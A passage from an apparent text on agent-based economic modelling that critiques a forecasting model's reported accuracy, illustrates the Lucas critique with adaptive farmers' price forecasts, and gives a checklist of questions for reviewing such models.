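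Jaraiz's model has about 2,000 workers and some 340 firms, and uses a single table of what each industry buys from the others. Firms start up and go bankrupt until the simulated economy resembles the table. The simulation then runs for 12 more months to forecast the next year's growth.

| Forecasts by Jaraiz's model | Result, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Austria, 2011–2019 | Average error 1.22 |
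| Austria, five "non-crisis" years | Average error 0.42 |
| Sweden, normal years | Average error 0.80 |
| Germany | Too high by 3.7 on average |
| France | Too high by 2.76 on average |

Jaraiz compares the 0.42 with 0.48 for the best professional forecaster of the Austrian economy. But the two Austrian figures imply an average error of about 2.2 points in the other four years, and nobody knows in advance which years will be normal. Austrian growth stayed between about 0% and 3% throughout the period, so forecasting 2% every year would have given an average error of less than 1 point, which is better than the model did over the nine years.

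Two other choices make the forecasts look better than they are. Jaraiz dropped runs in which the simulated economy collapsed, up to 8% of them, although a model that sometimes collapses for no reason has a fault that users should know about. The forecasts also use tables that statistical offices publish after the year has ended, so nobody could have made these forecasts at the time. The large errors for Germany and France, which Jaraiz reports openly, are the most informative results because they suggest that the model needs to include trade between countries.

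This evidence suggests that detailed agent-based models can forecast about as well as standard ones in some countries and periods, but it does not show a consistent advantage. Forecasts also test a model mostly under existing policies, while people often want a simulated economy to study new ones.

### When a new policy changes people's rules

In 1976 Robert Lucas argued that economists can't use behaviour observed under one policy to predict the effects of another, because people adapt their decision rules to the policy. Suppose a crop price changes each season for both lasting and temporary reasons, and the two kinds of change are equally large on average. Farmers forecast the price by moving their previous forecast part of the way towards the latest price, and their forecasts are most accurate when they move it 62% of the way. The government then introduces a scheme that cuts the variance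 of the lasting changes to a tenth, and the most accurate share falls to 27%. If the price jumps by 10, a model with the old rule predicts that farmers will expect 6.2 of the rise to last, but farmers who have adapted expect only 2.7 and plant less than the model predicts.

This is a serious objection to agents with fixed rules, but Lucas's argument also applies to rational agents whose model of the world is wrong. A rational-expectations model assumes that farmers understand and believe in the scheme from the first season. Real farmers may doubt that it will last, and they might take years to notice the benefit of switching to the better rule, which would reduce their squared errors by only 12%. The modeller can also misjudge the scheme. If she thinks it removes all lasting price changes, her rational farmers will ignore every price rise and forecast worse than real farmers who learn from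 experience.

In the forecasting experiments, participants followed trends under positive feedback and mostly did not under negative feedback, which counts against carrying a fixed rule from one market to another. Under positive feedback, most groups had not settled at the rational price after 50 rounds, which counts against assuming that people adapt at once. For a particular policy, the best evidence is a survey of forecasts before and after a similar change, or an experiment that changes the policy halfway through. A fixed rule passes if its estimated coefficients stay the same after the change, and rational expectations pass if forecasts are right on average from the start of the new policy. Models in which agents learn or switch between rules need a separate test, because the agents may also start to do so at a different speed.

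Without such evidence, a modeller can vary the behavioural parameters within the policy experiment. In the Keynes+Schumpeter model, lowering the weight in the adaptive rule from 0.65 to 0.2 reduced unemployment from 3.9% to 3.4%, while abolishing the tax reduced it to 0.6%. If a tax cut led firms to revise that weight, the direction of the tax effect would probably stay the same, but it might change if they switched to regressions.

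### A checklist for reviewers

| Question | Failure it can catch |
|---|---|
| Does the program reproduce a case worked out by hand, and do its accounts balance? | Money that leaks away by 0.1% per period |
| Could each reported check have failed? | A planner that wins every test against markets where 41% of sectors have no firm |
| Did the modeller choose the number of runs to suit the smallest difference that matters? | An unemployment estimate of 4%, give or take 3.4 points |
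| Did the modeller vary the parameters widely enough, and examine the whole run? | A β that seems unimportant because firms chose almost at random at every value tested |
| Does the result hold when agents move in a different order? | Cooperation that exists only when everyone moves at once |
| Does it hold under another plausible rule? | Unemployment of 2% with one forecasting rule and 21% with another |
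| Does the model match individuals as well as averages? | A rule by which everyone gives half, when people give all or nothing |
| Did the modeller make predictions before seeing the data, and compare them with a simple forecast? | An average error larger than that of forecasting 2% growth every year |
| Did the modeller report the bad years and the discarded runs? | An error of 0.42 points that leaves out four years of nine |
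| For a policy question, what evidence shows how people's rules will change? | Farmers who keep an outdated rule, or who adopt the perfect one overnight |
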